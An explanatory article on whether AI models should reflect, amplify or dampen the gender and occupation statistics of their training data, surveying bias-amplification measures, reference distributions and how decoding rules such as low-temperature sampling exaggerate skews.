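# Should AI models match the statistics of their training data? Reflection, amplification and alignment

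## What it means for a model to reflect or amplify its data

A generative AI model learns from a large body of human-made examples, called its training data or corpus, and then produces new text or images. Its output carries over regularities from those examples, including who tends to appear in which role. If most of the engineers in the training text are men, most of the engineers in a language model's stories will probably be men too. The proportion of men may be the same as in the data, higher, or lower, possibly so low that most of the engineers are women.

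Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave in line with human goals and preferences. The question for this field is whether matching the data is a standard an aligned model should meet, a minimum it should improve on, or neither. Most of the evidence concerns gender and occupation, partly because governments publish counts of men and women in each job, which researchers can compare with a model's output. Findings about gender at work may not apply to other attributes, such as religion or age.

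### How a model gets from data to output

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model receives passages from a corpus and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the passage. Suppose the corpus often contains the phrase "the engineer picked up", followed by "her" in a quarter of cases and "his" in the rest, and nothing earlier in the passage helps predict which. The best prediction is then to give "her" a probability of 25%. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards the frequencies of its corpus. The resulting model, called a base model, has learned only to predict text.

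Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on instructions with good answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards for completing a task. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, point out that this stage rewards success, compliance or preferred responses. None of these depends on how often something appears across many answers. For example, raters who judge stories one at a time won't penalize an assistant for making every engineer a man.

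Decoding, the last step, turns the model's probabilities into words. One common rule, sampling, draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a model that gives "her" a 25% probability writes it in about a quarter of runs. Another rule always picks the most likely word, so the same model writes "his" every time. A claim about a model's rates is therefore a claim about the model together with a decoding rule and a prompt.

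### One model, different labels

In a hypothetical case, women make up 25% of the engineers in a training corpus and 30% of the engineers in the workforce. Each figure is a base rate, the share of cases in a stated population or corpus that have a given property. The reference distribution is the set of base rates with which someone compares a model's outputs. Five models each write a thousand short stories about an engineer, and the share of women among these engineers differs from model to model.

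A model reflects the reference distribution if it produces women at the same rate. It amplifies a skew in the reference if its outputs lean the same way more strongly, dampens the skew if they lean the same way less strongly, and reverses it if they lean the other way.

| Women among the model's engineers | Compared with the corpus (25%) | Compared with the workforce (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | amplification | amplification |
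| 25% | reflection | slight amplification |
| 30% | slight dampening | reflection |
| 50% | dampening, until no skew remains | dampening, until no skew remains |
| 80% | reversal | reversal |

The second and third rows matter most. A developer who checks the 25% model against its corpus will report that it faithfully reproduces its data. An auditor who checks it against labour statistics will report that it under-represents women. Both are right, because they agree about what the model does and differ only in what they compare it with.

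In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested three systems that work out which person a pronoun refers to. According to official statistics, 38.5% of managers in the United States were women. In the large collection of web news that the systems drew on for gender counts, women accounted for only 5.18% of mentions of managers. The systems predicted no female managers at all. Rudinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the task, because a system has to pick one person for each pronoun, which can turn a difference in percentages into an all-or-nothing result. The systems amplified the imbalance by either comparison, since their share of female managers was about five percentage points below the share in the news text and more than 38 below the share in the workforce. Most of the gap between the predictions and the workforce was already present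 in the news text.

### Four things to compare a model with

A model's output can be compared with its corpus, the world, what people believe, or a chosen ideal, such as equal numbers of men and women. If survey respondents guess that 20% of engineers are women, a model that produces 25% dampens the skew in their belief, although it reflects its corpus and amplifies the skew in the workforce.

If the reference is an even split, a model can match it or favor one side, but it can't amplify, dampen or reverse a skew, because the reference has none. Choosing an ideal as the reference also turns a descriptive question into a normative one. Counting engineers can establish whether 30% of them are women, but not whether a model should show 30% or 50% women.

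Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, had ten older language models fill in a missing word such as "he" or "the sister" in sentences about people's jobs. They checked whether each model's preferences agreed with the census, and separately whether they fell between 45% and 55% for each gender. For US occupations, the large version of the model BERT agreed with the census in 49% of cases and fell within the 45–55% range in 12%. RoBERTa, a related model, scored 43% and 0.3%. Its 43% may be misleading, because every match was an occupation in which women predominate, and it got no male-dominated occupation right. A model that favoured female words for nearly every job would produce the same pattern, so a model can agree with the census fairly often while hardly tracking it.

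Reference points drawn from real data also differ. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, placed 685 occupations on a scale from −1 (entirely female) to 1 (entirely male). The US labour figures averaged 0.08, text from Google News 0, and Google Images 0.15. They also collected gender associations from 2,500 people for a broader set of 2,986 social categories. People's answers were more male than the news text and slightly less male than the images. A model that exactly matched the labour figures would therefore have less male skew than the images but more than the news text, which has none on this measure.

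### Why the corpus and the world differ

A corpus's statistics depend partly on who writes the text and for what purpose. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), note that sports pages report more sport than crime and that encyclopedias and fiction describe different events. Corpora with different mixes of genres therefore have different base rates, even if every sentence in them is true.

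Writers also choose what is worth mentioning. Gordon and Van Durme found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times in about a trillion words of web text. The United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006, yet the text contained more than twice as many mentions of plane crashes as of motorcycle crashes. Gordon and Van Durme called this discrepancy between reality and its description in text "reporting bias".

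The same bias includes leaving out what people expect others to know already, so writers rarely mention that a man has two legs. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) points out that, as a result, the text models learn from under-represents likely events and over-represents unlikely ones.

Collecting more text does not obviously help, because the extra text comes from people with the same habits. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) examined captions in LAION, a web collection of images with their descriptions. It estimated that only 0.1% of the captions actually described where one thing was in relation to another, while 3.2% contained the word "black". Adding captions translated from other languages did not improve models' performance on the paper's tests of skills like spatial reasoning. Telling annotators to write about counts and positions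 did raise the share of captions that included them.

Models do not always inherit these distortions. Kamath and colleagues mention that "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana", and that models trained on images and text handle such cases well enough. Earlier studies had found that small language models amplified reporting bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked language models for the typical colours of objects and found that very large ones, trained on text alone, overcame some kinds of reporting bias. A model can therefore represent the world more accurately when it does not match the word frequencies in its corpus.

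Reporting bias could make text about work either more or less male than the workforce. A journalist may mention an engineer's gender only when she is a woman, which would raise women's share of the mentions, or may mostly quote senior engineers, which would lower it. Researchers also have to define "the rate in the corpus", and two studies that measured it differently reached different results. Rudinger and colleagues used counts of mentions, in which women's share was systematically lower than their share of the workforce. Guilbeault and colleagues measured how closely words associate with male and female terms, on a scale running from the most female category to the most male, and found news text less male than the labour figures.

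In *Gender bias in machine learning*, Menis–Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) classify errors in machine translation by comparing them with both the training text and the real workforce. Translating "the plumber" as a man matches both, since 98% of plumbers and heating engineers in Britain are men. They call this under-representational bias. Translating "the doctor" as a man matches only the text, which they call stereotypical bias. Google Translate chose the masculine form in Greek and French even though women have outnumbered men among doctors across 28 European countries since 2013. When neither the text nor the workforce explains the choice, they suspect the algorithm.

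### Two meanings of calibration

A model is distributionally calibrated when it produces things at the same rates as they occur in the reference distribution. The word "calibration" more often refers to confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) sets out the standard definition of confidence calibration, which uses only the probability a model assigns to the answer it picks. Of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct.

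A model can be calibrated without matching the rates in its data, and vice versa. One model might guess the gender of engineers drawn at random from the example corpus by answering "man" every time, with 75% confidence. It is right 75% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it never answers "woman". A second model might answer "woman" at random in a quarter of cases and give every answer with 100% confidence. Its rates match the corpus exactly, but it is right in only 62.5% of cases (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). When each question has one correct answer, matching the rates lowers accuracy. Stories about invented engineers have no correct answer, so only the model's rates can be judged.

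Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, make the same separation. They call the calibration of a model's confidence "semantic calibration" and use "distributional" mainly for models that reduce many valid answers to a few clichés. They also describe how a model that has just read that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can repeat that figure but assign different probabilities when it simulates the flips. Asking a model what share of engineers are women is therefore a poor test of how often it will write about engineers who are women.

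### An earlier case: image search

The choice between references predates generative models. Kay, Matuszek and Munson, in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), took the top 100 Google Images results for each of 45 occupations in July 2013 and compared the share of women with US labour statistics. The results slightly exaggerated the majority gender of a job, though the statistical evidence for this was weak (p = 0.06). They also under-represented women overall, so that an occupation with 50% women would have about 45% in its images. Both effects lowered the share of women shown in male-dominated jobs, while in female-dominated jobs they roughly cancelled out.

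*Who's a CEO?* (2015), a University of Washington press release about the study, shows that the pattern varies by occupation. Women were 27% of chief executives but 11% of those shown in image search results, which is amplification. They were 56% of authors but 25% of those shown, which reverses the majority. Telemarketers were evenly split in the workforce but 64% female in the images, so the search results created a skew. For nearly half of the occupations, including engineers, the two figures were within five percentage points.

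Kay and colleagues also tested whether such results influence the people who see them. Participants' initial estimates of the gender balance in various jobs were fairly accurate. Two weeks later, they saw search results that the researchers had manipulated, and on average about 7% of their new estimates came from these results. The experiment measured only this immediate effect. Participants also rated results more highly when the images matched the stereotype for the job, which gives a search company a commercial reason to keep the exaggeration.

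From this, Kay and colleagues drew three models of representation that a designer could adopt. A stereotype model accepts or increases the exaggeration, a reality model corrects results to match the workforce, and a balanced model moves them towards equal numbers. They declined to pick one. Their list has no separate model for matching the corpus, and their study could not determine whether the skew came from web pages or from Google's ranking. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) extends the typology to language models. It adds one pattern for outputs that reduce stereotypes and two for groups that appear too often or too rarely whatever the job. It uses labour statistics to describe the workforce, without claiming that the workforce should look that way.

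Which of the five engineer models is faulty depends on the answer to the alignment question. Suppose the right reference is the workforce, which is 30% women. If matching is the standard, the model that writes 50% women misses by 20 points and is worse than the one that writes 25%, which misses by 5. If matching is a minimum, the 25% model fails and the 50% model passes, but the minimum doesn't settle whether 80% is acceptable. If matching is neither the standard nor a minimum, the rate alone isn't enough to judge a model, because a sociologist who wants a realistic sample of engineers and a publisher who wants pictures for a children's book may reasonably want different numbers from the same model.

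## How amplification is measured

Comparing two percentages is enough to show whether a model amplifies a skew in a single occupation. But models depict people in hundreds of roles, and researchers who want an overall score have to decide how to combine the comparisons. Two reasonable methods can give opposite answers for the same outputs.

### The first measure

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, proposed the measure that many later studies adapt or criticize. They studied classifiers, which label existing images rather than create new ones. Their two datasets were imSitu, which labels the activity in a photograph and the person doing it, and COCO, which lists the objects in a photograph. For each activity or object o and each gender g, they calculated a bias score:

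b(o, g) = c(o, g) / [c(o, man) + c(o, woman)]

Here c(o, g) is the number of times o and g occur together. Women were the cooks in about 66% of the cooking images in imSitu's training labels, so b(cooking, woman) was 0.66. In the trained model's predictions for new images, it was 0.84. If the new images resemble the training images, as the measure assumes, a model that reflected its data would have stayed near 0.66. The amplification for cooking is the difference, 0.18.

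For an overall score, Zhao and colleagues took the majority gender for each activity, subtracted its share in the training labels from its share in the predictions, and averaged the differences. The average was 5.0 percentage points for imSitu and 3.6 for COCO. It was higher, at 7.2 points, for activities that were already more than 70% male or female. Only 46% of activities became more skewed, so the positive average came from large increases in a minority of them.

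They also tried to remove the amplification with "corpus-level constraints." Their algorithm labels all the test images, compares the gender ratio for each activity with the training ratio, and penalizes the combinations that are too common. It then labels the images again, for up to 100 rounds. The goal was reflection, with every ratio within five points of its training value. On COCO's test images, amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.021 and accuracy barely changed.

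### Three faults in the score

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found three faults in this measure and built a small numerical counterexample for the first two.

One fault is that the score only counts groups with more than an equal share of a label. Suppose a label applies to 40 of the 50 people in group 1, 10 of the 50 in group 2 and 20 of the 30 in group 3. Only group 1 counts toward the score, because it has 57% of the people with the label and the other groups each have less than a third. If a model labels group 1 correctly but gives the label to no one in group 2 and everyone in group 3, the differences between the groups grow. The score is still zero, because group 1 still has 40 of the 70 labels.

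The score can be inconsistent even when the dataset contains only groups 1 and 2. A model that wrongly removes the label from ten people in group 2 scores 0.2, and one that wrongly gives it to ten people in group 1 scores 0.033, although both errors widen the gap between the groups by the same amount.

The formula can also give misleading scores when groups differ in size. Suppose a label applies to 30 of the 90 people in group 1 and 20 of the 30 in group 2. Members of group 2 are twice as likely to have it, but group 1 supplies most of the cases because it is larger, so the formula treats the label as skewed towards group 1. A model that gives the label to all of group 2 and nobody in group 1 exaggerates the real pattern as much as possible, yet it scores −0.6, which counts as a decrease in bias. Wang and Russakovsky found this problem in COCO, which has about 2.5 times as many men as women.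 Men were 56% of the people in images with ovens, less than their share of the whole dataset, so ovens are associated with women. The model reduced men's share by a further ten points, and the formula scored this as a decrease in bias.

The remaining fault arises when a model predicts both the person's gender and the object. The model might wrongly add keyboards to its labels for pictures of men, or wrongly label people next to keyboards as men, and both errors raise the same score. In COCO, men's share of the people with keyboards rose from 0.70 in the training labels to 0.83 in the predictions, one of the increases Zhao and colleagues singled out.

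Wang and Russakovsky compared the predictions with the true labels and found that the model predicted keyboards in 0.20% of the images of men, although 0.32% contained them. In images that contained keyboards, it labelled 78% of the people as men, although only 70% were. The fault was therefore in the gender predictor, and retraining the model to recognize keyboards would not have fixed it.

### Separating the two directions

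Wang and Russakovsky's own measure, directional bias amplification, deals with all three faults:

BiasAmp = 1 / (number of groups × number of labels) × Σ [y × Δ + (1 − y) × (−Δ)]

The sum covers every pair of a group a and a label t, and the fraction in front turns it into an average. The term y is 1 if the group and the label occur together more often than they would by chance (P(a and t) > P(a) × P(t)), and 0 otherwise. Comparing with chance, instead of with an equal share, allows for groups of different sizes.

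The term Δ is the change between the data and the predictions. When y is 1, a rise counts as amplification. When y is 0, the minus sign makes a fall count as amplification, because a combination that was already rare has become rarer. Researchers calculate Δ in two ways:

- Influence of the group on the label: Δ = P(predicted t, given true a) − P(true t, given true a)
- Influence of the label on the group: Δ = P(predicted a, given true t) − P(true a, given true t)

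Each version starts from a true label and measures one kind of prediction, so errors in the gender predictor can't affect the score for objects. In the example with 90 and 30 people, the label's rate falls from a third to zero in group 1 and rises from two thirds to one in group 2. Both changes are by a third and follow the existing skew, so the first version gives 0.33, whereas the old measure gave −0.6.

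An experiment by Wang and Russakovsky shows why the separation matters. They trained models on COCO images in which they left people visible, partly obscured them or covered them completely. On the old measure, amplification rose from 0.010 to 0.019 as more of each person was hidden, which made it look as though removing signs of gender worsened the bias. On the directional scores, gender's influence on the object labels fell slightly, from 0.001 to −0.005, while the objects' influence on the gender labels rose from 0.027 to 0.049, because the model had little else on which to base a guess.

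*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) later adopted the group-to-label version, partly because it accounts for different base rates. It calls negative scores dampening and notes that a model that scores zero may still be biased, since it may have kept all the bias in its data. A negative score can also hide a reversal. If women's share of cooks fell from 66% to 40%, the majority would change from women to men, but a signed difference would show only a large decrease.

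Part of the original amplification also arose because the COCO model labelled 75.6% of people as men when 71.2% were. Wang and Russakovsky changed the decision threshold, the score above which the model labels someone a man, until the predicted share matched the true one. Measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001, compared with 0.021 under the constraints.

In the original study, about 87% of COCO's objects had a male majority, so predicting too many men overall would raise the score for nearly all of them. On this dataset, most of the average amplification seems to have come from one setting rather than from exaggerated links between men and particular objects. But the 0.001 is an average on the old measure, so errors on individual objects may cancel out.

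### Why zero amplification can be unfair

A classifier that labels every image correctly has zero amplification, because its predictions have the same rates as the true labels and every Δ is zero. Reducing amplification therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Demographic parity, a fairness standard that requires equal rates of a prediction in every group, rules out perfect accuracy if the true rates differ between groups. Because an amplification score is calculated as if the labels were correct, it can't be used to detect problems with the labels themselves.

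Wang and Russakovsky illustrate this with COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. They compared two racial groups and found amplification close to zero at almost every threshold for calling someone high-risk. At all realistic thresholds, however, the groups had very different false positive rates, which are the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool had classified as high-risk.

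A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Two groups each have 100 defendants, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second go on to reoffend. A tool flags 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second, matching the base rates exactly, so amplification is zero. In both groups, 70% of the people it flags reoffend. The tool has therefore wrongly flagged 18 of the 40 people in the first group who did not reoffend (45%), but only 9 of the 70 in the second (13%).

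The labels are also doubtful in this setting because they typically come from arrest records, which depend on whom the police arrest as well as on who commits crimes. Wang and Russakovsky note that one could argue that a tool with no amplification is necessarily unfair, because it perpetuates the biases in those records. They think the measure is better suited to tasks with a known correct answer, such as some kinds of bot detection.

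### Choosing the base correlation

Sentence completion, like story writing, has no correct answers, so researchers must choose a reference distribution, which Wang and Russakovsky call the base correlation. They tested FitBERT, a version of BERT that fills in blanks, on 20 sentence templates and 32 occupations. They then scored the same probabilities for "he" and "she" against different references:

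| Base correlation | Influence of occupation on pronoun |
|---|---|
| Equal use of "he" and "she" | 0.137 |
| Counts from English Wikipedia | 0.037 |
| US labour statistics for 2016 | −0.125 |

The model amplified the skew in Wikipedia, one of its training sources, but not the skew in the workforce. The Wikipedia result is weak evidence about the training data because its margin of error (0.031) was almost as large as the score. Wang and Russakovsky also counted how often occupations and gendered words appeared together, so "She went to see the doctor" would count as a female doctor.

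Equal use has no skew, so to score the model against it, they had to take the direction of each occupation's skew from another dataset. The negative score against the labour statistics is less reassuring than it looks because FitBERT favoured "he" overall. This increased the skew in some occupations and reduced it in others, and the changes roughly cancelled out.

The choice of reference matters just as much for newer models. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six language models, 30 times each, to create a character who was a chief executive in the United States. Women made up between 77% and 100% of the characters. Women are 33.0% of actual chief executives and 49.8% of US residents. The models therefore reverse a large male majority if the reference is actual chief executives, but US residents are split so evenly that there is almost no skew to reverse.

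In a larger test of 51,840 outputs, Zheng and colleagues compared the characters' demographics first with the population of the country in the prompt and then with equal shares for every category. They measured the difference as a distance from 0 to 1. For the same outputs, changing the reference moved the score for a given combination of country, role and attribute by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, depending on the model.

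### Measures for generated text and images

Most measures for generative models compare the share of a group in the outputs with its share in the reference. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared how far each share was from an even split:

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Amplification is |G − 50| − |T − 50|, where G is the percentage of women in the generated images of an occupation and T is the percentage in the training images. If women are 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% in the generated ones, amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points. The formula ignores which gender is the majority, so a change from 25% women in the training images to 75% in the generated ones would give zero. Seshadri and colleagues therefore excluded occupations whose majority changed. This avoids the error but leaves reversals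 out of their average. The result also depends on how closely the chosen training captions resemble the prompts.

The signed mean difference keeps the direction. Researchers subtract the reference share from the model's share for each occupation and average the results:

signed mean difference = (1 / N) × Σ (model share − reference share)

The average difference between a group's share of a model's outputs and its share of the reference data shows whether the group appears too often overall, but opposite errors cancel out. The sign of the difference also doesn't show whether the model amplifies an imbalance. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) calls the difference in women's share for an occupation the "amplification gap". One of the image generators it tested made 22% of social workers women, compared with 82% in the US workforce. This gap of −60 percentage points is a reversal,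 because it turns a majority of women into a minority. For engineers, most of whom are men, a negative gap would be amplification.

Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares, so with two genders it equals the absolute difference in women's share. It works for more than two categories, such as age groups. Two alternatives, Kullback–Leibler (KL) and Jensen–Shannon divergence, use logarithms of the ratios between shares. KL divergence can grow without limit if one distribution lacks a category that the other contains. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two.

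*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports all three for eight image generators, with the world population as the reference. For the ages of people generated by one model, Flux, total variation distance was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.42. KL divergence was 0.86, but its interval ran from 0.70 to 4.44, so it would be a poor basis for ranking Flux against another model. A higher score can also mean a closer match, as it does for the score based on Jensen–Shannon divergence in *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (2026), which compares generated images with US and EU labour statistics.

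A correlation shows whether a model's shares rise and fall with the reference shares. It can be high even if every share is wrong. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that image generators' output correlated positively with labour statistics across 75 professions, but concluded from percentage-point differences that the generators amplified gender imbalances.

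Regression separates two patterns that a single average combines. Researchers plot the model's share for each occupation against the reference share and fit a line:

model share = intercept + slope × (reference share − centre)

The intercept shows whether a group appears too often or too rarely at the chosen centre. A slope above 1 means the model exaggerates the differences between occupations, and a slope below 1 means it reduces them. Van der Linden and colleagues used a logistic version, whose S-shaped curve keeps the fitted shares between 0% and 100%. They centred it on the median occupation because, with a centre of 0%, the intercept would describe an occupation with no women, far from most of their data.

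Entropy measures how varied the people within one occupation are. With two genders it is 1 if the split is even and 0 if everyone has the same gender:

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is women's share. Entropy doesn't depend on which gender is more common, so a model that makes every nurse a woman and one that makes every nurse a man both score 0. van der Linden and colleagues also report a simpler version, the share of outputs in the most common category.

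### Two models that divide the measures

Suppose women make up 20%, 50% and 80% of the workers in three occupations. Model A produces 2%, 50% and 98% women, and Model B produces 35%, 65% and 95%.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the reference | 1 | 1 | Whether shares rise and fall with the reference |
| Signed mean difference | 0 | +15 points | Whether women appear too often overall |
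| Mean change in distance from 50% | +12 points | +5 points | Whether occupations become more one-sided |
| Mean total variation distance | 12 points | 15 points | How far the model is from matching |
| Regression slope | 1.6 | 1 | Whether differences between occupations grow |
| Regression intercept, centred on 50% | 50% | 65% | The model's share for an evenly split occupation |
| Mean entropy (reference: 0.81) | 0.43 | 0.72 | How varied the workers in an occupation are |

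Model A amplifies both skews. The slope detects this, but the signed mean difference does not, because 18 points fewer women in one occupation offset 18 points more in another. Model B adds 15 points to the share of women in every occupation, which dampens the skew in the male-dominated occupation, amplifies it in the female-dominated one and creates a skew in the balanced one. Model A is closer to the reference on average, so someone who cares only about matching the reference would prefer it, while someone worried about exaggerated stereotypes would prefer Model B.

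Model B's score of +5 comes entirely from the balanced occupation, which had no skew to amplify. Without that occupation, Model B's score falls to 0, because a 15-point decrease and a 15-point increase cancel out, while Model A's score rises to 18. The intercept also depends on where the regression is centred. If the regression for Model A were centred on 20% instead of 50%, its intercept would be 2%, an under-representation of 18 points. This is how van der Linden and colleagues could find women slightly over-represented on average but under-represented at the median occupation.

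Some real models resemble Model B, though less neatly. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten language models write story openings about characters in 106 occupations. They calculated a signed mean difference and Kendall's tau, a correlation that uses only the order of the occupations. GPT-4o mini's share of male characters was on average 22 points below men's share of the US workforce. Its ranking of occupations from most male to most female still agreed fairly well with the workforce (0.59) and better with people's ratings of how male each job seemed (0.67). Both measures are needed because the mean difference alone would suggest that the model had abandoned stereotypes, and the correlations alone would hide the shift towards women.

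The slope is the most direct of these measures of amplification, and the intercept helps distinguish a general shift from exaggeration. Neither shows which occupations reversed their majority, so researchers still need to publish the shares for each occupation.

### Measures based on prediction

Several recent measures replace counts with a test of how easily one label can predict another. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, train a small separate model, which they call an attacker, to predict an image's label from the person's gender, or the reverse. They do this once with the true labels and once with the classifier's predictions. If D is the attacker's success with the true labels and M its success with the predictions, then:

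DPA = (M − D) / (M + D)

The score lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value means amplification. One reason for the change is that measures based on counts can miss amplification when the data is balanced. Suppose that half of the cooks in a dataset are women, and that most of the women wear hairnets but most of the men do not. A classifier may learn to label anyone cooking in a hairnet as a woman. On a balanced dataset, Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure is zero whatever the classifier does, because any rise in women's share of the predicted cooks means an equal fall in men's share, and the two cancel out.

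Tokas and colleagues tested this on 6,156 COCO images with equal numbers of men and women for each of 12 objects. As they hid more of each person, the classifier relied more on the background, including unlabelled objects such as ski poles. DPA rose from 0.02 to 0.10, while the directional measure stayed at zero.

Tokas and colleagues argue that adding a little bias to an unbiased dataset is worse than adding the same amount to a very biased one, and dividing by M + D reflects this. An increase from 0 to 0.05 scores 1, while an increase from 0.90 to 0.95 scores about 0.03. But any increase from zero scores 1, however small, so the score alone can make a trivial change look extreme.

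The two approaches can give results with opposite signs. Tokas and colleagues trained a simple classifier on COMPAS data to predict defendants' race and whether they were arrested again. For the influence of rearrest on predicted race, the directional measure gave −0.078 and DPA gave +0.063. The directional score was negative because the link between race and rearrest was weaker in the predictions than in the data. DPA instead compares the predictions with labels that are equally inaccurate but have random errors, so the researchers first randomly changed 31% of the true race labels. This weakened the link in the data more than the classifier had, so the classifier appeared to amplify it.

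The directional measure and DPA also differ in which datasets count as unbiased. Suppose 50 of 200 male applicants and 25 of 100 female applicants get a job. This dataset counts as unbiased under the directional measure because 25% of each group succeeded, but as biased under DPA because the four combinations of gender and outcome have unequal counts. Tokas and colleagues recommend the directional measure for cases like this, and DPA for cases where equal counts are a sensible ideal, such as photographs of men and women indoors and outdoors.

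Image captions need another method because their wording can be biased. In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) hide the gendered words in captions and train an attacker to guess the person's gender from the rest. They compare how well it does on a model's captions and on human ones.

To check that their measure detects differences in wording, Nair and colleagues selected human captions with equal numbers of men and women for each object but different verbs, such as more men "lying" and more women "sitting" on beds. As they increased the imbalance from 30:20 to 45:5, their estimate of bias in the captions rose from 0.64 to 0.89, while the count-based measure stayed at 0.50, which indicates no bias. They also point out that some of the captioning models they tested had not trained on these human captions. For those models, the score measures the difference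 in bias between two sets of captions, not amplification of training data.

### Variation between training runs

Two models with the same design and data can differ in amplification because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. Wang and Russakovsky trained three types of image classifier five times each on photographs of celebrities. The types ranked consistently on accuracy, but their ranges for amplification overlapped too much to show which was fairer. Training optimizes for accuracy, so it can produce equally accurate models with different biases. Changing the ratio of majority to minority examples in the data, such as young women to older women, had a larger effect than the variation between training runs. Wang and Russakovsky also surveyed 48 fairness papers and found that 25 reported at least one fairness result without error bars.

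Audits of generative models are also subject to sampling error. Gupta and Brown produced 100 images for each combination of occupation and model, which gives a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points either way. In 16 of their 80 combinations, the share of men was too close to 50% to tell which gender was in the majority. More images would reduce this uncertainty, but they would not show how another training run of the same model would have turned out.

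## Why a model trained to match its data may not do so

A model gets its best possible pretraining score by reproducing the frequencies of its data exactly. If pretraining worked perfectly, the model would not amplify them. The amplification that researchers find must therefore come from imperfect pretraining or from something that happens afterward.

### The loss is lowest at the data's own rate

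Developers train language models to minimize cross-entropy, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose 70% of the engineers in a corpus are men, and nothing earlier in a passage gives the engineer's gender away. If the model gives "his" a probability of q and "her" the rest, its average loss is:

loss = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7, where the loss is 0.611. The loss rises to 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.765 at q = 0.9, and it grows without limit as q approaches 1, because a model that gives "her" zero probability has infinite loss the first time "her" appears. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) note in *Distributional Generalization* that one may therefore expect good probability estimates from a very large network with unlimited data.

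However, the loss changes little near its minimum. If the true rate of "his" is 70%, a model that gives it a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.639, less than 5% above the best possible, so training can end with a nearly perfect loss and a rate that is ten points off. The argument also depends on four assumptions: the network can represent the right probabilities, it sees enough data to learn them, nobody trains it on a different objective afterwards, and the decoding rule samples in proportion to its probabilities. Real models depart from all four to some degree.

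### Decoding can turn 70% into 100%

Even a model with perfect probabilities can amplify. If the decoding rule always takes the likelier word, every engineer is a man.

Sampling at a low temperature is a milder version of the same thing. Temperature, T, is a setting that raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the share of men becomes:

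0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 84%

At a temperature of T = 1 the share stays at 70%, and at T = 2 it falls to 60%, which is dampening. An even split stays even at any temperature. At T = 0.5, a 90% majority becomes 99%. A logistic regression of the model's shares on the corpus shares would have a slope of 1/T, which is 2 at T = 0.5, and would show no general shift towards either gender.

Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least p, and drops the rest. With p = 0.9, it leaves a 70–30 split unchanged but removes the 5% option from a 95–5 split, so it under-represents the rarest groups most.

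The mismatch can grow if a model's outputs become training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) gives the example of a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. A model that labels a random two thirds of new examples as nurses preserves that ratio, while one that favours the majority makes the imbalance worse each time. If every new model learned perfectly from its predecessor's output at T = 0.5, the majority's share in a 70–30 split would grow to 84%, then 97%, then 99.9%.

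### Samplers that throw away unlikely words

Most language models write one token after another, so sampling at T = 1 draws exactly from the model's probabilities. Diffusion language models instead start with a row of blanks and fill in a few at each step, in any order, so the decoding rule must choose which blanks to fill as well as which words to put there. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Gets Unmasked?* that the choice of blanks can amplify stereotypes even at T = 1.

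By default, LLaDA, an open diffusion model, draws a word for every blank, keeps the words with the highest probabilities and erases the others. If a blank has a 70% probability of "he" and 30% of "she", a drawn "he" has a fair chance of being kept, but a drawn "she" will probably be erased, and the next draw again has a 70% chance of producing "he".

Che and colleagues proved that such a rule multiplies the odds of the more likely word by at least one, as long as the words written elsewhere don't change the probabilities at that blank. They measured a multiplier of about 2.3 for LLaDA and about 50 for a second model, Dream. LLaDA's multiplier would raise a 70% probability to 84%, as would halving the temperature.

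They then generated stories about people in 60 occupations and compared women's share of the protagonists with the probability that the model had given to a female protagonist before writing anything. The slope was 1.80 under LLaDA's default rule and 1.53 under a rule that picked the blanks without regard to the words drawn. Both rules ran at T = 0.5, so erasing unlikely words accounts for only about a third of the default rule's excess over 1. Raising the temperature didn't remove that part. The default rule's slope stayed above 1.4 at every temperature up to 1.3, while the other rule's slope fell below 1. When the researchers instead drew the gender from the model's probabilities and wrote the pronoun in first, the slope was 1.04.

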